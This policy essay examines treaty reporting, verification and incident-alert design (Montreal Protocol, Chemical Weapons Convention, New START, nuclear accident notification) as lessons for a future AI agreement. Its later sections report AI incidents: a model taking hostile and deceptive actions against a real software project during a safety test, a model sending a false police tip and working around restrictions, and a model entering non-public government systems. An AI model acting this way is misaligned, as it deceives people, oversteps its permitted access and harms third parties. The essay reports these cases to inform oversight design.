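Scholars of international law have long disagreed about how to interpret figures like the Montreal Protocol's 98%. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments generally mean to keep the treaties they join, and that most failures come from ambiguous rules, a lack of capacity, or the time it takes to change an economy or a bureaucracy. They therefore recommended clearer rules, regular reporting and technical help rather than sanctions, which they thought were hard to organise and seldom effective.

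George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom disputed this in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They defined the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty requires little, so nearly all parties comply, and the high compliance rate is weak evidence that the treaty changed anything. As an agreement gets deeper, states gain more by cheating, and the other parties need a stronger threat to deter them.

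A simplified version of their argument applies to reporting. Suppose a government gains *g* by hiding an activity, others discover the omission with probability *p*, and the government loses *L* if they do. If it cares only about the expected result, it will report honestly when *pL* is greater than *g*. With a one-in-five chance of discovery and a loss of 10, hiding is worthwhile only if the government gains more than 2. Most governments would gain almost nothing by concealing their imports of an old refrigerant, so even a weak system gets honest reports. A government might gain 50 by concealing a weapons programme. At the same odds of discovery, deterring it would take a loss of more than 250, and training officials to fill in the forms would make no difference.

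The Chayeses' side can fairly reply that a government's gain from cheating is hard to observe, so a critic can call any successful treaty shallow after the fact. It can also point to the Montreal Protocol, a demanding treaty that required its parties to phase out whole families of industrial chemicals. But the Protocol combined help with trade restrictions, and chemical companies were developing substitutes, so both sides can claim it as evidence.

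Researchers later tested the effect of legal commitment more directly, using an International Monetary Fund (IMF) rule. Governments that accept the rule promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted it were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that many had removed their restrictions before accepting, so those that accepted were mostly governments already inclined to comply. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared governments that had been similar before some of them accepted the rule, and still found an effect. The IMF case suggests that a binding promise can change behaviour, but that simply comparing governments that make the promise with those that don't will exaggerate the effect.

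Governments often accept a legal ban without letting anyone check that they are keeping it. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Nearly 40% had no independent verification, self-reporting or procedure for consultation. The article's heading gives the figure as 40% of regulated weapons, but the researchers counted agreements. The count came from a two-day research event, so it is best treated as a rough estimate. Some of these agreements may also have needed little oversight, for example if they banned the open use of a weapon in war. Still, the count is consistent with Downs and his colleagues' suspicion that states prefer promises that require little of them. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification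 in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

If the Chayeses are right about most governments, an AI treaty with a reporting duty should begin with precise definitions and money for training. It will also need ways to catch false reports if a few governments or companies have a great deal to hide. Both could easily be true, since the same duty would apply to a small country with no large data centres and a state with a secret military project.

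### Which AI duties could be binding early

Early binding duties would work best for facts that a government already has or can easily obtain, and that it loses little by sharing. Each party could name the national authority responsible for AI reporting, send an annual account of its laws on frontier models, and file a short yearly return stating how many training runs above an agreed compute threshold took place on its territory. Most countries would report none, but they should still have to file, because otherwise nobody can distinguish a country without large training runs from one that is hiding them. The BWC's cover form already allows this kind of return with its "nothing to declare" option.

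The first two duties could begin as soon as the treaty takes effect. The yearly return would have to start later, because even the EU, the United States and China would first have to close the gaps in their disclosure laws. The treaty could give parties two years after joining to do this, and could help poorer countries pay for the staff.

AI negotiators could also follow the Paris Agreement in making procedures binding while letting each party decide the substance of its commitments. Each party would have to publish a policy on the most capable models, state the limits it sets for itself and report on them in a common format. Governments that reject international limits might accept this, but it would mainly produce information. Ambitious governments could restrain their developers while others adopted limits that their companies already met, and both would fully comply with the treaty.

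Dangerous capabilities, stolen model weights and military projects are much harder to get reported, because governments and companies may gain a lot by concealing them. A binding duty without checks could produce incomplete reports like those submitted under the BWC. Parties could start with a voluntary exchange using fixed questions, and make answers compulsory once they have agreed on how to verify them. In 2025, Switzerland similarly proposed that BWC parties consider turning some of the existing forms into legally binding declarations if they decide to build a verification system.

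Until then, a voluntary AI scheme can probably expect reports from somewhat more than half of those who have promised them, with many reports arriving late. Reporting under the BWC reached about 60% only after 37 years and an extensive training programme, and the companies that signed the Seoul commitments delivered at a similar rate. These rates are only a rough guide, because companies under commercial and legal pressure may behave differently from governments. The reports' content would vary more than the rates suggest, and would be least reliable where a participant had the most to hide. A secretariat with the authority to read every report and publish its questions would help, because the BWC's experience suggests that governments won't read the reports themselves.

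The reporting rate would also be a poor measure of success, because advanced AI development is so concentrated. If every country except the United States filed a report, the rate would exceed 99%, but the reports would miss roughly three-quarters of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. The secretariat should therefore publish both the number of parties that have filed and the estimated share of the world's AI compute that their reports cover.

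## Declarations: what must be reported and in what units

Declarations can be useless, even when every government files on time, if each government counts something different. Drafters therefore have to specify what the parties report, in what unit, above what threshold, against what baseline, in what format and how often. The Montreal Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and New START set different reporting rules because the figures served different purposes. The Montreal Protocol limits national totals, the CWC monitors civilian factories that could make weapons, and New START capped two rivals' missiles, bombers and warheads.

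### National totals under the Montreal Protocol

*Article 7* of the Montreal Protocol (Ozone Secretariat) requires each party to report how much of each chemical it produced, imported and exported each year. Each party must list separately the amounts it destroyed and the amounts its factories used as feedstock, a raw material converted entirely into other chemicals. The data are due within nine months of the end of the year. Each party also reports once on a baseline period and may use estimates if it lacks actual data. The protocol sets most of its limits as a percentage of that baseline.

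The forms in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/12* begin with six yes-or-no questions, each leading to its own form, so a country that only imports the chemicals completes just one. Officials must enter a zero where they have nothing to report. They report plain tonnes and leave any deductions to the secretariat, so every country's data go through the same calculation. To avoid double counting, the forms leave out chemicals inside finished products such as refrigerators.

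The protocol limits both production and consumption. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so nobody has to track a chemical after its sale. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3* weights each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential (ODP), the damage a tonne does to the ozone layer compared with a tonne of CFC-11. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex C* lists an ODP of 0.055 for HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, and 0.11 for HCFC-141b, a chemical used to make foam.

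Suppose a country produces 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 and uses 200 of them as feedstock. It exports 400 tonnes of HCFC-22 and imports 300 tonnes of HCFC-141b. The secretariat would calculate its consumption as follows:

- Production: (1,000 − 200) × 0.055 = 44 ODP tonnes
- Imports: 300 × 0.11 = 33 ODP tonnes
- Exports: 400 × 0.055 = 22 ODP tonnes
- Consumption: 44 + 33 − 22 = 55 ODP tonnes

Because consumption is weighted by ozone-depleting potential (ODP), the country would gain by switching to a less harmful chemical. If it imported 700 tonnes of HCFC-22 instead of HCFC-141b, its consumption would fall to 38.5 ODP tonnes, whereas an unweighted total would stay at 700 tonnes.

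Consumption in this sense is an accounting figure and can be negative. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2025) puts the EU's consumption of CFCs in 2024 at minus 292.4 ODP tonnes, because the calculation subtracts old stocks that companies destroy. The figures are still easy to compare with a limit. China, for example, consumed 7,487 ODP tonnes of HCFCs that year, 61% less than its baseline of 19,269.

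A country's baseline can determine whether it is in compliance. Bosnia and Herzegovina was 1.4% over its 2024 limit on HFCs, a group of chemicals that the protocol weights by their effect on the climate. It has asked for a baseline revision that would put it back in compliance. The choice of baseline years also affects behaviour. For most developing countries, the HFC baseline depends partly on average consumption from 2020 to 2022, several years after the parties agreed on the rule in 2016, so a country that used more HFCs in those years earned a higher limit. An AI treaty that capped chips or compute relative to some future year would similarly reward governments for buying as many chips as they could before then. Choosing a date before the negotiations began would be safer.

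### Factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Many ingredients of chemical weapons also go into pesticides, plastics or medicines. The CWC therefore sorts chemicals by risk into three lists, called schedules, with different duties for each. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, blister agents and other chemicals with very few peaceful uses. A state may produce no more than one tonne of them a year, according to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*.

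For Schedule 2 chemicals, the duty to declare depends on how much a plant handles. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the threshold at 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical. A plant must be declared if it produced, processed or consumed more than that amount in any of the previous three years, or expects to in the next one, so cutting back for a single year doesn't remove the duty.

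Industry makes many Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk, and their reporting threshold is 30 tonnes across a site, according to the UK government's guidance for British companies, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). States must also list plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of other organic chemicals, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in many chemical weapons.

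Routine inspections of Schedule 2 plants begin at ten times the declaration threshold, so the OPCW learns about many plants that are too small to inspect routinely and can notice when one approaches the inspection threshold. At the end of 2024, it knew of 457 Schedule 2 facilities, of which 229 were subject to inspection (OPCW, 2025).

A Schedule 2 declaration names the plant's owner, address and main activities, and gives its production capacity, the quantity of each chemical, the purpose and any countries the plant exported to directly. States declare the past year's activities by the end of March and the next year's plans by about 1 November. If a plant later adds an activity to its plans, the state must declare it at least five days before it starts. Late filing is common. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists only 72 states that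 met the March 2026 deadline, though about 100 usually file eventually.

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes how the United Kingdom's national authority, an office in the department, collects data from about 350 organisations a year, including companies and universities. In 2025, nine organisations declared Schedule 2 activities above the threshold, none declared Schedule 3 activities and 66 declared large-scale production of other organic chemicals. In another category, 253 organisations supplied figures on smaller quantities, which the office adds up into national totals. British law sets no minimum for these quantities, so the country collects more from its companies than it passes on in detail.

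The OPCW can check trade figures because the exporting and importing states both report each transfer. In the declarations for 2023, it found discrepancies in 567 (70%) of the 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the threshold. A discrepancy need not mean that anyone diverted a chemical, since a shipment may leave in December and arrive in January, or the two customs services may classify it differently. But with so many discrepancies, a real diversion would be hard to notice. The records were much better for Schedule 1 chemicals, where both states had notified and declared 28 of the 29 transfers. States have far fewer of these transfers to track, and must notify the OPCW of each one beforehand.

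Mistakes also persist within individual countries' declarations. After 108 of their 200 industry inspections in 2024, inspectors recommended that the declaration include more information. Three further visits were to plants that weren't subject to inspection, because of errors in their declarations. These problems arose 27 years after the convention entered into force, in an industry used to weighing what it makes. A first round of AI declarations would probably contain at least as many errors, most of them innocent.

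### Single weapons under New START

New START went further than either of these treaties by tracking individual missiles and heavy bombers, each of which had a unique identifier. Twice a year, the United States and Russia exchanged data on the number, location and technical characteristics of their long-range nuclear weapons, and between exchanges they used 43 types of notification to keep the shared database current. The U.S. State Department's *The New START Treaty* lists 812 deployed missiles and heavy bombers for the United States and 494 for Russia in March 2012.

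Identifiers let inspectors test a declaration by checking a few items. If inspectors find a missile whose identifier is listed at another base, or isn't in the database, they have found an error without counting the rest of the arsenal. If a government declared only totals, it could hide a surplus by moving missiles so that each base held the declared number on the day of a visit.

New START also changed how the parties counted warheads. Under START I, each missile counted as carrying the maximum number for its type, whatever was on it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) notes that the last START I exchange, in July 2009, attributed more than 5,900 deployed warheads to the United States, while the Pentagon put the true number below 2,200. The older rule was easier to check, because inspectors only had to confirm that a missile did not exceed its assigned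 maximum. New START required each side to declare the number on each missile. This was more accurate but needed more intrusive access, with inspectors allowed to pick a missile and count its warheads.

### Tanker owners and visible rules

The best evidence that the choice of unit affects compliance comes from oil tankers. Tankers used to fill some of their empty cargo tanks with seawater for stability and wash out others, then pump the oily water overboard before reaching port. An average ship lost about 400 tons of oil this way on each voyage, or 0.4% of its cargo. MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships, set both discharge limits and equipment requirements to address this.

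The discharge rules prohibit any visible trace of oil within 50 miles of a coast and more than 60 litres per mile farther out. They also limit the total for a voyage to 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity, or about 7 tons for the average tanker. The equipment rules require large tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, a system for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil, or both, depending on the ship's age.

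Owners preferred the discharge rules, which cost them less than the equipment rules. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, reports that separate ballast tanks added $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to each voyage, whereas careful handling of the oily water could save $17,000 a voyage. Oil and shipping companies had supported the discharge limits, and most shipping states had opposed the equipment rules. Yet Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found much higher compliance with the equipment rules. He attributed the difference to how the rules were designed, because both sets covered the same countries over the same period and both gave owners strong economic reasons to cheat.

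Missing equipment is much easier to detect than an illegal discharge. An inspector in any port can check whether a ship has the right tanks, but a patrol aircraft or ship usually has to find a discharge at sea. Enforcement also differed, because ports could detain a ship that lacked the equipment, whereas a discharge beyond the coastal zone was a matter for the courts of the country where the ship was registered. Visibility therefore probably explains only part of the result, although ports could not have detained offending ships without being able to identify them.

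The equipment rules had another advantage that an AI treaty may lack. Separate ballast tanks keep oil and water apart, so a ship that had them was likely to pollute less. Inspectors can count the chips in a building as easily as they can check a ship for tanks, but the count is a much weaker guide to whether anyone inside is doing something dangerous. AI negotiators will often have to choose between a unit that inspectors can check and one that measures what governments care about.

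### Candidate units for AI

| Unit | Who knows it | How well it can be counted | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Manufacturer, buyer and data-centre owner | Well, since chips are physical objects and can carry identifiers | What the chips are doing; smuggled chips |
| Data centres | Owner, power company and local authorities | Well, once the treaty sets a minimum size | Who is using the chips; work split between sites |
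| Training runs | Developer and, in part, data-centre owner | Fairly well, if the rules define where a run begins and ends | Capable models that need less compute |
| Models | Developer, and the public after a release | Poorly, because versions and copies multiply | What each model can do |
| Evaluation results | Developer and any outside tester | Tests are countable, but scores are hard to compare | Abilities that the test did not bring out |
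| Deployments | The company running the service | Fairly well for online services, hardly at all for published weights | Private copies; harm by a few users |

Chips are the closest equivalent to New START's missiles. Each is a durable object that a government could record by identifier and location, and inspectors could check a sample against the list. There are far more chips than missiles, so the database would have to be automated, and companies would need to update it whenever they replaced a faulty chip. Baker divides the task of checking such records into detecting chips on their way to undeclared locations, detecting chips already in use there, and detecting tampering with chips at known sites.

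Chip counts would also need weights, for the same reason that ozone-depleting chemicals do. A country with 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and 10,000 older ones that each perform 1 × 10¹⁴ would have 20,000 chips, but only as much computing power as 12,500 of the faster model. The parties could report the number of chips of each type and leave the conversion to the secretariat, which would apply one published table of weights to everyone.

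Trade in chips would also need clear reporting rules, because chips often pass through several countries. Under the Montreal Protocol, if a shipment only crosses a third country, the country of origin reports the export and the final destination reports the import. If the third country imports the goods and then sells them on, the parties report two transactions. An AI treaty could copy this rule. Experience with the CWC suggests the treaty should also require exporters and importers to record the same shipment number, so the secretariat can match their reports automatically.

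Data centres are easier to count than chips, and inspectors could use a list of them to know where to go. Governments may regard the locations as sensitive, but Baker points out that they have accepted similar disclosures before. Nearly all states reveal where their civilian nuclear facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. The main weakness of the data centre as a unit is that one site may have hundreds of customers. Its declaration would show how much computing is possible there, but states would need a second unit to report what work is being done.

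### The arithmetic of a training run

A training run describes the work more directly, and laws in the EU and California already use its size as a threshold. The time a run takes is the total number of operations divided by the number of chips and by the useful operations that each chip performs per second. "Useful" excludes the capacity that chips lose while waiting for data or for each other. For a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the times are:

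- 100,000 chips: 10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days
- 10,000 chips: 10²⁶ ÷ (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 25 million seconds, or about 290 days

A site with 1,000 such chips would need almost eight years. A treaty with this threshold could therefore ignore small data centres, as long as their owners do not combine them. Ten linked sites with 10,000 chips each could in principle finish in the same 29 days as one large site, so the threshold has to apply to the whole run across all sites. At this speed, the largest developers could complete a dozen such runs between annual declarations.

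The calculation is less reliable for checking whether a company has left something out. At the same speed, 100,000 chips can perform about 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. Inspectors could subtract the declared training runs and other work from this total, much as the Montreal Protocol calculates consumption, and ask about the remainder. But a chip's useful speed depends on the software and the type of work. If it could be from 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the yearly total could be from 0.95 × 10²⁷ to 1.58 × 10²⁷, a difference large enough to hide six undeclared runs above the threshold.

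Chip-days would make a better unit. One chip working for one day is one chip-day, so the run above takes about 2.9 million chip-days, and 100,000 chips provide 36.5 million in a year. The company would assign every chip-day to a declared training run, to other work or to idle time, and the three would have to add up to the total. Inspectors could check the number of chips and the dates without first agreeing on how efficient the software was. The secretariat would still need an estimate of speed to decide whether a run had crossed the threshold, but a dispute about speed would no longer hide missing work. A company could still mislabel training as something else, so inspectors would need a way to check how the chips had been used.

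The CWC's separate thresholds for declaration and inspection would also suit training runs. A treaty could require declarations for runs of at least 10²⁵ operations and inspections for those of at least 10²⁶. A 10,000-chip site would reach the declaration threshold in 29 days, so the secretariat would learn of many mid-sized projects that inspectors would never need to visit. It could also see how many runs stopped just below the inspection threshold. Many such runs would suggest that companies were splitting or trimming their runs to avoid inspection. Any threshold in operations will become outdated as developers learn to do more with less compute.

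### Models, evaluations and deployments

Models are an awkward unit for declarations because a developer may train one large model, produce several smaller ones from it and update each of them every few weeks. Counting every update as a new model would send the secretariat thousands of entries of little interest, but counting none would let a model change greatly without a new declaration. A workable rule might require a new entry when further training exceeds a fixed share of the original compute, or when the developer gives the model a significant new ability, such as control of a computer. The second test would require judgement, so companies would sometimes disagree about it in good faith. Each entry should also identify the training runs behind the model so that inspectors can trace it to particular chips and dates.

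Evaluation results come closest to what governments want to know, which is whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid. But like the tanker discharges, they are hard for an outsider to confirm. A score depends on the questions, the tools the model may use and how hard the testers try to get its best performance, so a developer that tries less hard will report a safer-looking model. Negotiators could start with something more like the equipment rules and have developers declare that they ran a named test on a specific version of the model, on a given date, with a minimum amount of effort and an outside tester present. Those facts are fairly easy to check. Developers could report the scores on the same form, but the parties should not base a binding limit on them until independent testers can reproduce them.

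For deployments, the obvious figure is the number of users, which a company running an online service knows well. It would help a government judge how far a failure could spread. It is much less useful for assessing the most serious misuse, which may take only one user, or a model that a company uses only for its own research. The chip-days spent running each model would cover internal use too, and would come from the same records as the training figures. Neither measure works once a developer has published the weights, because nobody who copies them has to report back. For these models, the useful entry is the publication date, since the developer cannot withdraw the copies.

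The first AI declarations could therefore begin with the number and type of chips at each large data centre, then the chip-days each large training run used. The parties could file a baseline chip register soon after the treaty took effect and update it twice a year, as under New START. Entries on models and tests would build on these records. If the parties began with evaluation scores instead, they would have the figures that matter most but no independent record of which models should have been declared.

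## Notifications and incident alerts

A chip register that the parties update twice a year can be almost six months out of date. Treaties cover such gaps with notifications of individual events. Most are routine messages about planned activity, but a few are alerts that something has gone wrong. Governments have been much less reliable at sending these alerts.

### Routine messages under New START

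The United States and Russia sent each other about 2,000 notifications a year under New START, or five or six a day, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026). The messages passed between nuclear risk reduction centres in the State Department in Washington and the Ministry of Defence in Moscow, which were staffed around the clock. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to create the centres in 1987.

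New START specified which events required a notification. One was a heavy bomber spending more than 24 hours outside its home country, as Arms Control Today's *New START Hits 1,000 Notifications* explains. Russia also had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a new missile left its Votkinsk plant. American inspectors had watched the plant's gate for two decades, until START I expired in December 2009. Under New START, American analysts knew from the notice when to look for a missile leaving, and a later notification recorded its arrival at a base. A missile that departed but never arrived anywhere would have left a gap in the shared database.

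None of these triggers required an official to decide whether an event was serious or who was to blame. A duty officer only had to know, for example, that the bomber had been abroad for 25 hours. The messages were quick to translate and check because they followed set formats, and sending one was not an admission of fault. According to the European Leadership Network, both governments considered the monitoring arrangements highly successful. However, they kept nearly all the messages classified, so outsiders can't assess their accuracy.

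In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to use the same centres for warnings about cyber incidents, but did not specify precisely what should trigger one. The first known use came in October 2016, when the Obama administration warned Moscow about interference in the US presidential election. Over those three years the centres handled thousands of missile notifications. Missile movements are frequent and legal, whereas governments deny most hacking, so the volumes would have differed anyway. Still, good equipment and trained staff were not enough to make cyber warnings routine.

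### The convention written after Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not tell its neighbours, and made a brief public announcement only on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that summer and adopted it in September. It entered into force in October and now has about 130 parties.

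The duty to notify depends on three conditions. An accident must involve a civilian or military reactor, a fuel plant, a waste store or another listed facility or activity. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. The release must also have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that could matter for radiological safety in another state.

The state must then notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected "forthwith", giving the accident's nature, time and exact location. It must follow up with what it knows about the cause, the amount and composition of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and any steps to protect people outside the site. It must also answer other states' questions promptly. Each party names a contact point, and the IAEA's is available at all hours.

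The convention leaves the most important judgements to the state that had the accident. It does not specify the radiation level at which a release becomes significant or how many hours "forthwith" allows. The duty to notify does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers said in 1986 that they would report those too.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel, but no government reported an accident. Masson and colleagues concluded in a 2019 analysis that the source was probably the Mayak reprocessing plant in Russia's southern Urals, which Russia denied. Because the concentrations elsewhere in Europe were too low to endanger health, Russia could have argued that it owed nobody a notification even if Mayak was the source, though other governments plainly wanted an explanation.

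### The American and Chinese incident channel

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a version of it at the White House later that week.

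Each government described the agreement in three sentences, which ChinaTechNews.com (2026) quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. The American text announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text called the dialogue a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", put the next exchange "in November 2026" and referred to "AI incidents". Super intelligence is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text does not use it. Neither text defines an incident, which probably matters more than the difference in names.

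Economic officials have led the work. China's commerce ministry said China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had held an earlier AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. Trade negotiators meet often, which helps, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could also interrupt the AI talks. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Neither government has explained how the AI and military channels would fit together.

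Bessent gave a fuller explanation on 10 November. He expected the governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command of them, and he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each government would use the channel to swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. China's public summary contained none of this detail. Its foreign ministry said only that it was willing to continue the dialogue and that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI worldwide, as the Russian news agency Sputnik reported in *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

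A week later there was still no public information on who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what the recipient of an alert should do, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Reports conflict on whether the channel exists. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV in *中美AI "拐点"？* (2026) that he understood it was already running. Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, a commentary on the Chinese website Huxiu, called it a concept and said it was unsettled who decides that a threat to national security is serious. In November, Bessent was still describing the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Since he negotiated it, his account is probably the most reliable.

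There is also no public evidence that the dialogue held its November round, although Trump and Xi discussed AI that month. In September, Bessent had said that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and communication, according to Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks, as reported in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,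 Bessent says* (2026) does not mention the dialogue or the channel in its account of his interview.

The channel might be meant for incidents like one from earlier in the year. CNN reported in September that American forces had prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship because an intelligence report, written with the help of a chatbot, wrongly described its cargo as nuclear-related. A senior analyst noticed the error just in time. Neither government has linked this case to the agreement. Reporting it to Beijing would have meant admitting both an intelligence failure and a planned boarding, and a government can easily avoid making such a report when the channel doesn't define which events require one.

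Even a prompt warning is of little use if nobody answers. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI agreement would do well to copy the duty to answer questions promptly from the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and to add a fixed time for acknowledging messages.

### A possible trigger and two incidents

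An AI version of the 1986 convention's trigger might require a party to send an alert when a model developed or operated under its jurisdiction acts against a real system or person without permission, and the action has caused or could have caused serious harm in another state.

The first incident happened in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took hostile and deceptive actions against a real software project. The test had live internet access, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, the institute reported that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent.

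This case would meet the proposed trigger if the project had users abroad, as many software projects do, and the action could have seriously harmed them. It would not meet a trigger that required actual harm. The rule should cover near misses because the replay showed that the behaviour could recur, so anyone else testing the same model had reason to know about it.

It is less obvious who should have sent the alert. A British government body ran the test, but an American company had developed the model. Under the proposed wording, both governments would have to send one. Under Bessent's description, in which each government reports incidents involving its own models, the United States would have to tell China about an incident in a British test, and could do so only after the institute or Anthropic had told it. The treaty should probably require the state where the model was running to send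 the first message and the developer's state to add what it knows.

In the second incident, also in July, another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked it as spam. *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported in October that the police considered the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the error "unacceptable".

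The proposed trigger would not cover the false tip, because an American company's model had contacted an American police force and nothing crossed a border. That seems right for an urgent international alert. But Anthropic found similar unintended actions on several other real websites, and in most of them the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Such a pattern can matter more than any single case. Parties could share minor incidents, including the false tip, in a quarterly summary without issuing urgent alerts.

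A third case from 2026 is a clearer match. According to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Because the action crossed a border and reached a government system, Australia would have been entitled to an alert from the United States. China would have been entitled to one only if the treaty required alerts to all parties.

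### Severity, deadlines and blame

An alert system needs a threshold partly because AI incidents are common. According to Wang, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had recorded 1,664 incidents of AI systems escaping control by August 2026, including 306 in July, or about ten a day. The same commentary cites a Stanford count of 362 AI safety incidents in 2025. The two counts cover different periods and use different definitions, so comparing them is a poor way to measure growth, but the difference shows how much the number of alerts would depend on how an incident is defined.

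Nuclear regulators rate events on an international scale from 0 to 7. A similar scale for AI would help governments sort incidents and compare them afterwards, but the deadline for notifying other countries should not run from the rating, because a reliable rating can take a month. Japan rated the first reactor accident at Fukushima as level 4 on 12 March 2011, raised the rating to level 5 six days later, and raised it to level 7, the highest, only in April.

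The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations offer a better trigger. Officials ask whether an outbreak is serious, is unusual, could spread across borders or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the state must give notification. It has 48 hours to assess the event and another 24 to report it. An AI version could replace the question on travel and trade with one about whether another government might mistake the event for a deliberate attack. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on this danger.

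An AI agreement needs deadlines for both companies and governments, because a government usually learns of an incident from a company. California gives companies 15 days to report, and the state office that receives the report need not pass it on. An American government that promised to alert China within 72 hours of an incident's discovery could therefore miss that deadline before learning of the incident. Each party would need a national law requiring companies to tell the government within perhaps 24 hours, leaving the government 48 hours to send a short first message. That message could give the time, the model, the kind of system affected, whether the model had stopped and whom to call. A report on the cause could follow in two weeks.

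Measuring the deadline from discovery creates another problem, since a company that doesn't look for incidents will never miss it. The false police tip might have gone unnoticed for just as long under a strict 72-hour rule. Parties should also require developers to review the records of any test with live internet access within a few days of the test. The alert should state when the incident happened and when the company found it, so that a long gap is visible.

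Governments and companies will also report more readily if an honest alert does not lead straight to punishment. South Africa reported the omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, soon after its scientists identified it, and within days many countries had banned flights from the region. American aviation has a better model, in which pilots can report safety problems to NASA in confidence, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot files within ten days.

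An AI agreement could similarly provide that an alert is not an admission of legal responsibility and that other parties may not use it as grounds for sanctions. A company would lose this protection by reporting late or leaving out facts it knew. Confidentiality should apply only to the exchange between governments, because the software maintainer and the Philadelphia police needed a prompt warning more than any foreign ministry did.

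### Notice before an event

Advance notice can prevent misunderstandings that a later alert could only correct. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other of long-range ballistic missile launches at least 24 hours ahead, giving the date and the launch and impact areas. When Russia stopped sending New START data in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices. China has no such agreement with the United States, but gave it some warning before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Pentagon officials welcomed the warning.

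Cyber tests on the open internet would be a good first subject for advance notices about AI. Under such a rule, the British government could have told the other parties before its institute's July test that a model with reduced safeguards would be online between certain dates, and named a contact who could stop the test. The notice would not need to reveal the model's abilities or the test's design. Advance notices of large training runs would be more sensitive because they could reveal a company's release plans, so they might give only the site, the starting week and a broad compute range.

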